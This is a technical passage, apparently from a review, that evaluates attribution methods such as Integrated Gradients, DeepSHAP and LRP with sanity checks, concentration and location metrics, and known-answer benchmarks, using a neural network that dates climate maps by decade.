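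The full paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), addressed the objection by reporting results with and without signs. It found that randomising the network's weights changed the gradients, as it should, but hardly changed guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on its way back through the ReLUs. Integrated Gradients and input times gradient fell in between. A bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when computed on absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the randomisation began.

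Multiplying by the input explains most of this. Suppose a map's standardised temperatures follow a normal distribution, and two networks have unrelated slopes, also normally distributed. Their input-times-gradient maps have an expected correlation of 0. Taking absolute values raises the expected correlation to about 0.39, because both maps tend to have large values wherever the temperature is far from average. A visual comparison of two such maps can easily mislead a climate scientist in the same way.

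Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested this explanation by leaving out the multiplication by the input's distance from the reference. This nearly halved the structural similarity (a measure of how alike two images look) between Integrated Gradients maps from before and after randomisation. Without the multiplication, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP also responded to randomisation. They recommend comparing maps made with and without the multiplication. This is a sensible diagnostic, but a map made without it is no longer an attribution, so it should not replace the map the scientist wants to interpret.

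Two other papers challenged the test in different ways. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that input times gradient and LRP pass if the class labels compete for each pixel and a label's score is set to zero wherever it loses. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) changed the task by using images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and training one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object for each network and gave clearly different maps for a random network. This evidence gives no reason to prefer gradients to guided backpropagation, even though guided backpropagation failed most clearly in the original study.

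The most damaging criticism of the randomisation test came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They found that guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP do badly on this test. Yet the same methods clearly beat gradients, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients in faithfulness tests that blur parts of a photograph. They give two reasons why the randomisation test may be at fault.

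Noise can improve a method's score, because two unrelated random maps have a correlation near zero, which is a perfect score. A method with very noisy maps will therefore score well whether or not the rest of the map depends on the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to be noisy.

The other is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If a grid point has no effect on the first layer's output, no change to later layers can make the network's output depend on it, so a faithful attribution stays at zero. Strongly active units also tend to keep dominating after randomisation. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single unit with random incoming weights. If one group of inputs to that unit has activations at least five times as large as those of another group of the same size, and the stronger group makes a positive contribution, the weaker group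 has at most about a 6% chance of exceeding it. A faithful method should therefore keep part of its map after randomisation, but the test will score it lower for doing so.

Binder and colleagues still accept that an explanation should depend on the network's weights. They would use the test only to detect whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank methods. Several of them had introduced LRP, which ranks low on the test, so they were not neutral. But the argument about noise applies to any correlation-based score, whether or not LRP is a good method.

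### Revised versions, and tests of the tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways that they had first proposed in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). The smooth version averages the attributions over about 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, so that less of the noise is left to lower the correlation. The efficient version drops the correlation altogether. It sorts the attributions into bins by value, computes the entropy H of the resulting histogram, and measures how much this entropy rises when all the weights are random:

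efficient score = (H after randomisation − H before) / H before.

A higher score is better. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. The rationale is that a randomised network should have a less orderly explanation. However, a histogram doesn't record locations. If randomisation moved all the credit from the North Atlantic to the Pacific but kept the same set of values, the efficient score would be 0, even though the explanation had changed completely.

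The revisions changed the rankings considerably. For example, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods on the efficient version. No method consistently ranked first across four combinations of network and data set, and in some combinations random numbers did not rank last. The outputs of all ten methods changed to some degree when the weights did, so all ten passed the yes-or-no form of the test.

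To find out whether the revised tests are more reliable, Hedström and colleagues used MetaQuantus, a companion library to Quantus. Like the study by Klotz and colleagues, it adds weak and strong noise to the inputs or the weights and gives each test a reliability between 0 and 1. For the pair of methods most relevant here, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, the results were:

| Data and network | Original test | Smooth version | Efficient version |
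|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, LeNet | 0.55 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.11 | 0.69 ± 0.05 |
| Small clothing pictures, LeNet | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.61 ± 0.12 | 0.63 ± 0.00 |
| Photographs, ResNet-18 | 0.58 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.05 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 0.53 ± 0.06 | 0.55 ± 0.03 |

Only the efficient version on handwritten digits clearly improves on the original. The others improve by less than the variation between runs, and all the scores are well below 1. As with the scores from Klotz and colleagues, even a high score would show only that a test is consistent.

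Nobody in the dispute defends a method that ignores the network's weights, but a lower correlation after randomisation is weak evidence that one passing method is better than another. Gevaert and colleagues left the test out of their benchmark because they consider it pass or fail. Practice has been slower to change, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the original top-down procedure with absolute rank correlations. It treats low similarity as a sign that its maps show what the network relies on.

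Bommer and colleagues also use the test for ranking. They keep the random explanation fixed while the network changes, so its correlation with itself is 1 and the skill score is 1 minus the method's correlation. If they had redrawn the random explanation, as they do for robustness, it would have scored close to perfect. They deliberately chose the worst case for each test, but as a result the skill score does not show that noise does well on this one.

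### Explaining a different decade

The random logit test changes the class being explained while keeping the network and the temperature map fixed. It computes one attribution map for the predicted decade and another for a randomly chosen decade, then measures their similarity, with 0 as the perfect score. Bommer and colleagues average the score over the other decades. If a method gives the same map for the 1920s and the 2060s, it cannot show why the network preferred one to the other.

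For neighbouring decades, though, similar maps may be correct. In the earlier example, warmth in the Southern Ocean raised the logits of both the 2060s and the 2070s by 2. A correct method has to give it 2 both times, which lowers the method's score on the random logit test. Bommer and colleagues attribute low skill on this test to the continuous warming trend, and recommend the test for tasks with clearly separate classes. The test would be more informative here if the user compared only decades that are far apart and left out the three output decades that have no simulated years, since the network never saw an example of them.

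The choice between logits and probabilities can reverse the result. With two classes, one probability rises by as much as the other falls, so the two Integrated Gradients maps are opposites. Their correlation is −1, which gives a skill of 2 on a scale meant to end at 1. For the same network and input, two logits that share most of their evidence could give a correlation near 1 and a skill near 0.

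### Concentration

A map that highlights a few regions is easier to interpret than one that shades the whole globe. Bommer and colleagues measured concentration in two ways, both based on absolute values. The first is the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, with pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ|.

It is 0 if one grid point has all the credit and ln 13,680 ≈ 9.52 if every point has the same amount, so lower is more concentrated. The other measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. With the d absolute values in increasing order,

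G = Σᵢ (2i − d − 1) · |aᵢ| / (d · Σᵢ |aᵢ|).

The Gini index is 0 if all the values are equal and close to 1 if a single point has all the attribution. For the toy map with attributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the entropy is 1.28 out of a maximum of 1.39, and the Gini index is (−3·1 − 1·2 + 1·3 + 3·4)/(4 · 10) = 0.25.

On a large map, entropy and the Gini index can give very different skill scores. Suppose a method confines its attributions to a tenth of the grid points and spreads them evenly there. Its entropy is ln 1,368 ≈ 7.22, against about 9.33 for the random explanation, so its skill is 1 − 7.22/9.33 ≈ 0.23. Its Gini index is 0.9, against about 0.33 for the random explanation, so its skill is (0.9 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.85. To reach a skill of 0.5 on entropy, the method would have to confine its attributions to about 106 points, less than 1% of the map. Bommer and colleagues recommend the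 Gini index for climate data because of the data's natural variability. The logarithm in the entropy is another reason to prefer the Gini index, since it would keep the skill low even for a fairly concentrated map with no noise.

Neither measure depends on where the attributions are, so shuffling all the grid points leaves both scores unchanged. More concentration is also not always better. Greenhouse warming affects most of the planet, so a network that dates maps by global warmth should have attributions all over the globe. Deleting every attribution below some threshold would improve both scores but make the explanation of such a network less accurate.

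### Overlap with a chosen region

Location tests do take account of where the attributions are. The user marks a region in advance, and the test measures how many of the k highest attributions fall inside it:

top-k overlap = (number of the k highest-attributed points inside the region) / k.

A score of 1 is perfect. Relevance rank accuracy is the same measure with k equal to the number of points in the region. For the region, Bommer and colleagues chose the part of the North Atlantic that contains the cooling patch, and they set k to 10% of the map, or 1,368 points.

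Based on the grid spacing, that region has only about 590 points. Even if all of them ranked at the top, the top-k overlap would be 590/1,368 ≈ 0.43. A random map would score about 0.04, so the highest possible skill is about 0.41 instead of 1. Relevance rank accuracy does not have this ceiling, so it is the better choice whenever the region is smaller than k.

The larger difficulty is that the test works only if the network uses the region. If the network relies on the Southern Ocean instead, the test will reject a correct attribution map and pass one that merely matches the scientist's expectations. Bommer and colleagues recognise that low scores may mean they chose the wrong region or the wrong size. A test that looks only for the highest values will also miss the cooling patch if it counts against the predicted decade, because its attributions should then be strongly negative. Before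 using the test to compare methods, a scientist could replace the region's temperatures with those of the reference input and see whether the logit changes. A large change would at least show that the network uses the region.

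## Testing methods on problems whose correct attribution is known

Marking a region in advance means guessing what the network uses. Researchers can avoid guessing by inventing a task based on a function for which they can work out each input's contribution on paper. They then train a network on examples of the function and check whether an attribution method recovers those contributions.

### A sum of separate functions

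Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, did this with an imaginary climate forecast. The input is a map of monthly sea surface temperature anomalies (departures from the normal seasonal cycle) at 458 ocean points. The output is a sum with one term per point:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

Each term involves only one point, so there are no joint effects to divide. Relative to an all-zero reference, point i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ).

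Each Cᵢ consists of six straight segments and equals 0 at 0. Suppose one Cᵢ has slope 1 up to an anomaly of 1 and slope 3 above it. At an anomaly of 2, the point contributes 1 + 3 = 4. Integrated Gradients multiplies the anomaly by the average slope and gets 2 × 2 = 4, while input times gradient multiplies it by the last slope and gets 2 × 3 = 6.

Mamalakis and colleagues drew a million maps from a normal distribution with the correlations of observed sea temperatures and gave neighbouring points similar functions. A network with six hidden layers, trained on 900,000 of the maps, explained just over 99% of the variance in the outputs for the other 100,000. A linear regression explained 65%. For each map, they then correlated each method's attributions with the known contributions. The average correlation was about 0.8 for Integrated Gradients, input times gradient and LRP-z, and almost zero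 for plain gradients.

The gradient map shows sensitivities, and it was clearly useless as a map of contributions. The tie at 0.8 is harder to interpret. If the network computed F exactly, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values would both equal Cᵢ(xᵢ) at every point, and each would have a correlation of 1 with the true attribution. So apart from error in the Riemann sum, the shortfall for Integrated Gradients must come from the difference between the network and F. That is a lot of error for a network that explains 99% of the variance, but errors at individual points can cancel in the total. The tie also doesn't show how well the methods divide joint effects, because F has none, and the methods disagree mainly because they divide joint effects differently.

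### Circles and squares

Mamalakis and colleagues built a second test for convolutional classifiers, using an unrealistically large training set. Each image contains circular and square frames of random size and position, and the network decides which shape covers more pixels. Relative to a blank image, the correct attribution towards "squares" is +1 for every pixel of a square frame and −1 for every pixel of a circular frame. The network has three pairs of convolutional and max-pooling layers followed by three fully connected layers, and it classified over 99% of 50,000 test images correctly.

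On the example images, the attributions had these correlations with the known answer:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Composite LRP | 0.8–0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5–0.6 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| Input times gradient, LRP-z | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP with positive contributions only | 0.1–0.2 |

Composite LRP uses the LRP-z rule in the fully connected layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers. Mamalakis and colleagues report that it also performed best across many images. DeepSHAP was the only SHAP variant in this test, and neither benchmark included GradientSHAP.

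They blame the lower scores partly on gradient shattering, the tendency of slopes in deep networks to vary almost randomly from one pixel to the next. Composite LRP smooths out this noise. The scores may also be lower because the known answer gives every pixel in a frame an equal share. That is a convention, since a single pixel is neither a circle nor a square. A network might recognise squares mainly by their corners and still classify nearly every image correctly. A correct attribution for that network would favour the corners and score lower than one from a method that smooths its maps.

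Mamalakis and colleagues also subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases so that the predictions stayed the same. DeepSHAP gave the same map as before. Integrated Gradients, still with a zero reference, now highlighted the outlines of the frames and assigned zero attribution to their interiors, because the frames' pixels had become 0, the same as the reference. If the reference had moved to −1 along with the blank background, Integrated Gradients would have given its original map, so the failure came from a badly chosen reference, not a separate weakness of the method.

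Finally, they explained a deeper network that counts atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air, in simulated weather. Integrated Gradients gave a map that looked like noise, while DeepSHAP and composite LRP highlighted the winds around the rivers. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the noise to the network's depth. However, this network was also trained on only 2,370 images, about 190 times fewer than the one for frames, and its accuracy was 62%. The noise could be due as much to a poorly learned function as to depth, and nobody can tell which without knowing the correct attribution.

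### The function and the network

Researchers disagree about whether known answers are a fair test. Mamalakis and colleagues support using them, pointing out that people who judge attribution maps by eye favour the maps they expected. Deletion tests avoid this problem, but they can show only that one method finds more important points than another, and even the best method tested may miss the most important ones. With a known answer, researchers can score each method independently of the other methods and of anyone's expectations.

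The objection is that the correct attribution is derived from F, while a method's attribution describes the trained network. If the network has learned something other than F, an attribution that is right about the network will disagree with the correct one and score lower. Mamalakis and colleagues accept this and consider the comparison fair only if the network approximates F very closely.

Two grid points are enough to show how far apart the function and the network can be. Suppose the temperatures x₁ and x₂ at neighbouring points are standardised and have a correlation of ρ = 0.98, and the true function is F = x₁ + x₂. A network that ignores the second point and computes 2x₁ still explains 99% of the variance:

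1 − (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 1 − 0.02/1.98 ≈ 0.99.

The correct attributions are (x₁, x₂) for the function but (2x₁, 0) for the network.

Only maps on which the two temperatures differ can correct this mistake during training, and the temperatures rarely differ by much. When a linear model is fitted to noisy outputs by least squares, the variance of the estimated difference between the two weights is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = 99 times that of their estimated sum. Learning how the credit divides between the points therefore takes 99 times as many maps as learning their total effect with the same precision. This is why the gap between function and network widens when data are few, because a training set can be large enough for good predictions but far too small to determine which of several similar inputs the network should use.

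The problem is more extreme for the decade classifier because it has far more grid points than training maps. Even a linear model's weights could change in more than 9,500 independent directions without altering its output for any training map. In those directions, the final weights depend on the starting weights and the training procedure, not the data.

### What correlated inputs do to attributions

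Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, measured the gap by repeating the sea temperature test under many conditions. They used nine increasing levels of correlation between grid points, and data sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps. They trained 360 networks, ten for each combination, which differed only in their random starting weights. They explained the networks with gradients, input times gradient and Kernel SHAP, but not with Integrated Gradients or DeepSHAP.

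Stronger correlations made agreement with the known answer much more variable. With strong correlations and few maps, some attributions matched the answer closely and others were far off. Unexpectedly, the average agreement didn't fall as correlations strengthened. With 1,000 maps it even rose at first, perhaps because smoother maps made the task easier to learn. With a million maps, agreement was high at every level of correlation.

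Krell and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned different functions or the methods had become less accurate. Two faithfulness tests, including faithfulness correlation, gave similar scores at every level of correlation. They concluded that the attributions still described the networks about equally well and that the networks had learned different functions. Both tests rely on masking, so this evidence is suggestive at best, but it fits the calculation for two grid points.

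Another result supports the same explanation. Krell and colleagues combined the grid points into square blocks, and agreement with the known answer rose substantially even with blocks of 2 by 2. Adding up the Kernel SHAP values of the points in a block worked as well as running Kernel SHAP on whole blocks. In the example with two points, the totals for the pair are 2x₁ for the network and x₁ + x₂ for the function, which are nearly the same. So the networks mostly disagreed about which of several neighbours to use. (In their earlier study of a network that predicts fog, explanations of groups and of single inputs differed greatly, so blocks are not always this harmless.)

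The ten networks' attributions agreed more with one another on maps where they agreed more with the known answer, and the relationship was roughly linear. A climate scientist with no known answer can therefore retrain the decade classifier several times and treat disagreement among the attributions as a warning. Agreement is less conclusive, because networks that learn from the same few maps can all make the same mistake. Krell and colleagues also tested only fully connected networks and additive functions, and they recommend repeating the study on other data.

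### Taking the answer from physics

Higgs and colleagues used a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, in which the variables interact. Because the system's equations are known, they could calculate how the true forecast depends on the starting state without using the network. They put these true derivatives into the formulas for the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients to get a separate physical reference for each. They compared exact Shapley values with the Integrated Gradients reference because it was the closest match.

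Each method agreed best with the reference built for it. Excluding the positive-only LRP rule, the correlation between magnitudes for the attribution methods was 0.86 to 0.99 against the matching reference and 0.19 to 0.33 against another method's reference. If a benchmark scores every method against one formula, its ranking can therefore mostly reflect which formula its designers chose.

The network explained 99.99% of the variance, but its attributions were furthest from the physics where its forecasts were best. The system circles within one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. In the lobes, small errors hardly grow, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well. Near the crossing, small errors grow fast in one direction, and the network has to learn that direction to forecast at all. For six of the seven methods, attribution error fell as this directional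 stretching increased, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. Forecast error rose weakly with stretching (0.23). Part of the pattern may come from the measure of agreement, which compares the directions of two sets of numbers and more easily gives a high score when one direction dominates.

More data might not have helped, since Higgs and colleagues had already trained on 128,000 states of three variables. Dating a map from the 2070s may resemble forecasting inside a lobe, because almost any warm region would suggest a late decade. A correct date would then be little evidence that the network had learned the right pattern.

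The same gap appears in much larger models. Higgs and colleagues describe a comparison of the AI weather model GraphCast with a conventional one. GraphCast's gradients were numerically exact for the network, but they overstated the effect of moisture in the real atmosphere by a factor of about ten.

### A controlled test on tables

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested attribution methods on invented tables with 5,000 rows and 20 columns. With 4,000 rows for training, the networks had about as many examples as the decade classifier but far fewer inputs. Three scores, each a function of a few columns, determined which of three classes a row belonged to, after some random noise. The other 14 or 15 columns had no effect. Katakam ranked the columns by the size of their attributions, ignoring signs, and compared the ranking with the known one:

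| Task | Method | Rank correlation with the answer | Share of credit on irrelevant columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | DeepSHAP | 0.642 | 16.0% |
| Linear | Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 24.5% |
| A few nonlinear terms | DeepSHAP | 0.511 | 40.9% |
| A few nonlinear terms | Integrated Gradients | 0.403 | 45.3% |
| Products of columns | DeepSHAP | 0.466 | 49.6% |
| Products of columns | Integrated Gradients | 0.432 | 52.6% |

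DeepSHAP beat Integrated Gradients on every task. However, DeepSHAP used a background set of 200 rows, while Integrated Gradients used only the average row as its reference, so some or all of DeepSHAP's lead may come from this difference.

An attribution method may be right to credit irrelevant columns, because the network may have used them. On the two harder tasks, the networks fitted every training label, including those that noise had made wrong. This required memorising individual rows, and the irrelevant columns probably helped. Katakam sensibly left misclassified rows out of the scoring, because the network may have used different features there than the true function does. But a network can also use irrelevant columns when it classifies a row correctly.

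On the two harder tasks, the attribution treated as correct is also questionable, because Katakam defined it as input times gradient of the true score. Take the score x₀x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 1, 0.8). Input times gradient gives (1, 1, 0.8), which ranks x₂ last. With a zero reference, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values both split the product equally between x₀ and x₁ and give (0.5, 0.5, 0.8), which ranks x₂ first. Only the second set adds up to the score of 1.8, but it would be penalized on the benchmark.

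Katakam's own method, which filters the gradient before multiplying it by the input's distance from the reference, had the best rank correlation on all three tasks. It came last of five in a ROAR test on real income data, though the differences were tiny.

### Salient features and informative ones

Planted features can also make a method look better than it is if they stand out. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs with three arrangements of a translucent watermark. In the informative arrangement, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced arrangement it appeared on half of each, and in the third it was absent from the training photographs. The networks trained on the informative arrangement relied on the watermark. Their probability of scoring a random dog above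 a random cat fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on balanced photographs.

If attributions reflected what a network had learned, those for the watermark should have been much larger in networks trained with an informative watermark than in the others. Clark and colleagues measured the average size of the attributions in the watermarked area relative to the whole image. The ratio was about 1 for photographs without a watermark and about 2 for those with one, whatever the network had been trained on. The presence of a watermark explained 64% of the variation in this ratio for Integrated Gradients and 63% for GradientSHAP. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained 2% of the variation for each method.

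Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions follow salient features far more than informative ones. For Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, the reference input may explain much of this result. The watermark brightened the photographs, and with a black reference, the usual default for Integrated Gradients, brighter pixels are further from the reference and so get larger attributions. When Clark and colleagues inverted the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, GradientSHAP gave the watermarked area less credit than before instead of more. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of network. The finding is still a serious warning against reading an unsigned attribution map as a list of what the network has learned.

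Clark and colleagues also define the correct answer differently. They require an important feature to be statistically associated with the class, which depends on how the data are generated and not on the network. Suppose region A's temperature is global warming plus the effect of El Niño, and region B's is the effect of El Niño alone. A network can date maps better by computing A − B than by using A, although B alone contains no information about the date. Their standard would count an attribution of −B to region B as a false positive, even though it is correct for the network.

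The dispute over known answers is largely about which of these questions a test should settle. Someone auditing a network needs to know that it uses region B, and scoring against the generating function can penalize an attribution that correctly shows this. A scientist studying the climate is misled by an error whether it comes from the network or the method, so the known answer is the right standard for judging the two together, but it is not enough for ranking the methods. A ranking is more convincing if it stays the same as the training set grows and the network approaches the generating function.

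### A synthetic twin of the decade classifier

A test version of the decade classifier would have the same grid, networks and number of maps, but would use invented dates whose causes are known. The proposed procedure below adapts the sea temperature benchmark and has not been tested.

1. **Make the maps.** For each year, average the 32 training and validation members to get the forced warming. Subtract that average from each member, which leaves 5,152 maps of weather. Multiply each of these by its own random number from a standard normal distribution, add them up and divide by √5,152. The result is a new weather map with the same correlations between grid points. Add new weather to each year's forced warming until there are 40 artificial members of 161 maps.

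2. **Choose the answer.** Give every grid point a function Cᵢ made of straight segments, with Cᵢ(0) = 0 and similar functions at neighbouring points. Define the apparent year of a map as T(x) = T₀ + Σᵢ Cᵢ(xᵢ), and scale it to run from about 1920 to 2080.

3. **Draw the labels.** Assign each map to decade k with a probability proportional to exp(−(T − tₖ)²/(2τ²)), where tₖ is the middle of the decade and τ sets how noisy the labels are.

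4. **Train the networks.** Use the original fully connected and convolutional designs, and set aside eight whole members for testing.

5. **Explain the difference between two logits.** For decades a and b, the correct attribution of grid point i is [(tₐ − t_b)/τ²] · [Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(xᵢ′)].

The last step uses a difference because the labels determine only the gaps between logits. The terms in T² cancel in the difference, leaving a sum over grid points, like F. With τ = 5 years, the factor for the 2060s against the 2050s is 10/25 = 0.4, so a region that makes the map look three years later contributes 1.2 logits. At that noise level, even a network that computed T exactly would get only about 68% of labels right, so τ should be somewhat smaller to match the real classifier's accuracy.

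The user should then repeat the experiment with 10 and 100 times as many members, and with several networks at each size. If a method scores badly with 40 members and well with 4,000, most of its error at the real size comes from what the network failed to learn. Scoring a map that involves no network, such as each temperature's distance from the reference, also helps. A method that scores no better than this map may only be showing where the year was unusual.

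Like the original benchmark, an additive twin contains no joint effects, so it can't test how methods handle them. The user can add some, such as min(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of points in the same 12-by-12 block, and score only the block totals. Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values may divide credit within a pair differently, but both give the pair the same total, so the correct block total is the same under either method.

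The additive version can first be used to test the software. Each Cᵢ is piecewise linear, so one layer of ReLUs with hand-set weights can compute T exactly. Integrated Gradients with enough steps, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP should all recover its contributions almost perfectly. If one of them doesn't, the code or its settings are wrong.

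## What the tests found on the decade classifier

No one knows the correct attributions for the real decade classifier, so the evidence comes from tests of faithfulness, robustness and the other properties. Bommer and colleagues ran the fullest comparison, which covers two of the four methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, alongside simpler methods such as plain gradients and LRP-z.

### Methods, tests and maps

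Bommer and colleagues applied nine methods to the fully connected network. Four measure sensitivity, using either the plain gradient or an average of it. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 150 noisy copies of the map, NoiseGrad averages it over 20 copies of the network with noisy weights, and FusionGrad combines 20 noisy maps with 20 noisy networks. The other five are attribution methods: input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP, LRP-z and the LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions. They also applied composite LRP to the convolutional network. This method reduces to LRP-z when all the layers are dense.

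Each property had two tests:

| Property | Tests |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz estimate, average sensitivity |
| Faithfulness | ROAD, faithfulness correlation |
| Concentration | Entropy, Gini index |
| Location | Top-k overlap, relevance rank accuracy |
| Dependence on the network and class | Parameter randomisation, random logit |

For most tests, Bommer and colleagues reported the mean skill over 50 randomly drawn maps, with a standard error equal to the standard deviation divided by √50. ROAD gives one score for a whole set of maps, so they repeated it for ten sets of 50.

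Bommer and colleagues drew the 50 maps from those the network had dated correctly, to within two years of the true year. If the fully connected network's errors on the test members were normally distributed, with its root-mean-square error of 5.1 years, only about 30% of the test maps would meet this criterion. They also drew from the training and validation maps, so the network had probably been fitted to most of the 50. The scores therefore describe explanations of maps that the network dates well. Bommer and colleagues report that including incorrectly dated maps did not qualitatively change the findings.

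### The fully connected network

Bommer and colleagues give these ranges of skill for the fully connected network, where 0 equals the random explanation and 1 is perfect:

| Test | Skill | Order of the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Both robustness tests | 0.85 to 0.93 | Little difference |
| Both faithfulness tests | Up to 0.6 | Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP-z lead; positive-only LRP reaches 0.42; sensitivity methods are lowest |
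| Gini index | Up to 0.47 | Attribution methods lead |
| Top-k overlap | Up to 0.33 | Positive-only LRP leads |
| Parameter randomisation | 0.58 to 0.99 | Sensitivity methods lead; positive-only LRP is last |
| Random logit | 0.10 to 0.58 | Averaging over noise helps; positive-only LRP is last |

Most of the clear differences are between attribution methods and sensitivity methods. The four candidate methods are all attribution methods, so these differences help little in choosing among them.

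If the robustness scores of 0.85 and 0.93 come from the same test, one method is about twice as stable as the other, even though the scores look close. Bommer and colleagues did not find Integrated Gradients significantly more robust than input times gradient, although earlier studies had suggested that averaging along a path would help. They attribute this to the low signal-to-noise ratio of climate data and the difficulty of choosing a suitable noise level.

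Some of the attribution methods differed in faithfulness. On ROAD, Integrated Gradients scored significantly higher than input times gradient. This makes sense because ROAD replaces up to half of the map, and input times gradient uses the slope at the actual map, which may be a poor guide to such large changes. DeepSHAP was also among the most faithful methods on ROAD, but it scored lower on faithfulness correlation, which masks only 40 points at a time. It still scored higher on that test than all the sensitivity methods, some of which had negative skill.

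Attribution methods also had more concentrated maps, but multiplying by the input could produce much of this difference. Suppose the slopes are random numbers, unrelated to the temperatures, and both follow a normal distribution. The map of slopes then has a Gini index of about 0.41, which corresponds to a skill of 0.12. Multiplying each slope by its temperature raises the index to about 0.57 and the skill to 0.36, since a product is large mainly where both factors are. A network that had learned nothing could therefore reach about three quarters of the best observed skill, 0.47.

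Top-k skill cannot exceed about 0.41 for the North Atlantic region because the region is so small. Bommer and colleagues call the location scores low, but a skill of 0.33 is a strong result. By the formula, it means that about 490 of the region's roughly 590 points are in the top tenth of the map. Scores were also low on relevance rank accuracy, which has no such ceiling. A method could score well on top-k skill and badly on relevance rank accuracy if most of the region ranks in the top tenth but not at the very top.

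Positive-only LRP had the lowest skill on the parameter randomisation test, 0.58, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.42 between its maps before and after randomisation. The missing signs could account for nearly all of that correlation, since even unrelated maps can reach about 0.39 without signs. The sensitivity methods did best, but noisy maps also score well on this test, so their lead is weak evidence that they describe the network better.

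### The convolutional network

For the second network, Bommer and colleagues kept one test per property. The methods ranked in broadly the same order as before on faithfulness and parameter randomisation, but results for robustness, concentration and location depended more on the network. Robustness varied much more between methods and was lower overall. Composite LRP was the most robust method but one of the less faithful, although it had come closest to the known answer in the circles-and-squares benchmark.

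The exact scores are printed on Bommer and colleagues' bar charts. The table below gives the ranges and comparisons from their discussion of the charts:

| Test | Network | Integrated Gradients | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Fully connected | 0.85 to 0.93 | Same range, slightly lower |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Convolutional | Above FusionGrad | Below FusionGrad |
| ROAD | Fully connected | Up to 0.6, above input times gradient | Among the four most faithful |
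| ROAD | Convolutional | High, but no significant gain over input times gradient | Lower than most attribution methods |
| Gini index | Fully connected | Up to 0.47 | In line with other attribution methods |
| Gini index | Convolutional | Slightly above the sensitivity methods | Lower than most attribution methods |
| Top-k overlap | Both | Up to 0.33 | Up to 0.33 |
| Parameter randomisation | Both | Below the sensitivity methods | Slightly lower again |

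Integrated Gradients did at least as well as DeepSHAP on every test where the discussion distinguishes between them. The gap was small on the fully connected network, where a user could reasonably choose either method, but Integrated Gradients was the safer choice on the convolutional network.

### Why DeepSHAP lost ground

Bommer and colleagues suggest two reasons for DeepSHAP's lower faithfulness. DeepSHAP is vulnerable to correlated inputs, and Shapley values are hard to apply to continuous data because they treat each feature as either present or absent. They add that the convolutional network learns patterns made of clusters of points, which would make correlations matter more. They think PartitionSHAP, which handles related features in groups, would suit this network better.

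These reasons don't explain the results well. Both networks used the same maps, so the temperatures were just as correlated and continuous for the fully connected network, where DeepSHAP did well on ROAD. Integrated Gradients doesn't account for correlations between inputs either, but its performance did not drop in the same way.

A further difficulty is that Bommer and colleagues' reference maps were all identical. SHAP's assumption of independent features matters when a method fills in absent features with values from a varied background set. If the identical references made their DeepSHAP in effect DeepLIFT, it never switched individual temperatures on and off.

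Max-pooling seems a more likely cause. DeepLIFT treats a convolution as a weighted sum, like a dense layer, so the maximum is the only new kind of operation in the convolutional network. The Shapley rule for maxima shares the credit within a pooling block, as in the example of the three men's prize, whereas Integrated Gradients can give it all to the window with the largest response. Software that always gives all the credit to that window would match Integrated Gradients in such cases.

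ROAD may not favour giving all the credit to the window with the largest response. If the two largest responses in a block are 5 and 4, masking only what the first window detects lowers the block's output by 1, because the output then comes from the second window. Sharing the credit might therefore even do better. An error in how the software handles the maximum would be more damaging, though the completeness check could detect it.

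The softmax is another possible cause. If Bommer and colleagues explained probabilities instead of logits, DeepSHAP might have attributed predictions to the wrong regions in both networks. This could also explain DeepSHAP's lower faithfulness correlation on the fully connected network, which is shallow enough that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients should give similar maps for the logits.

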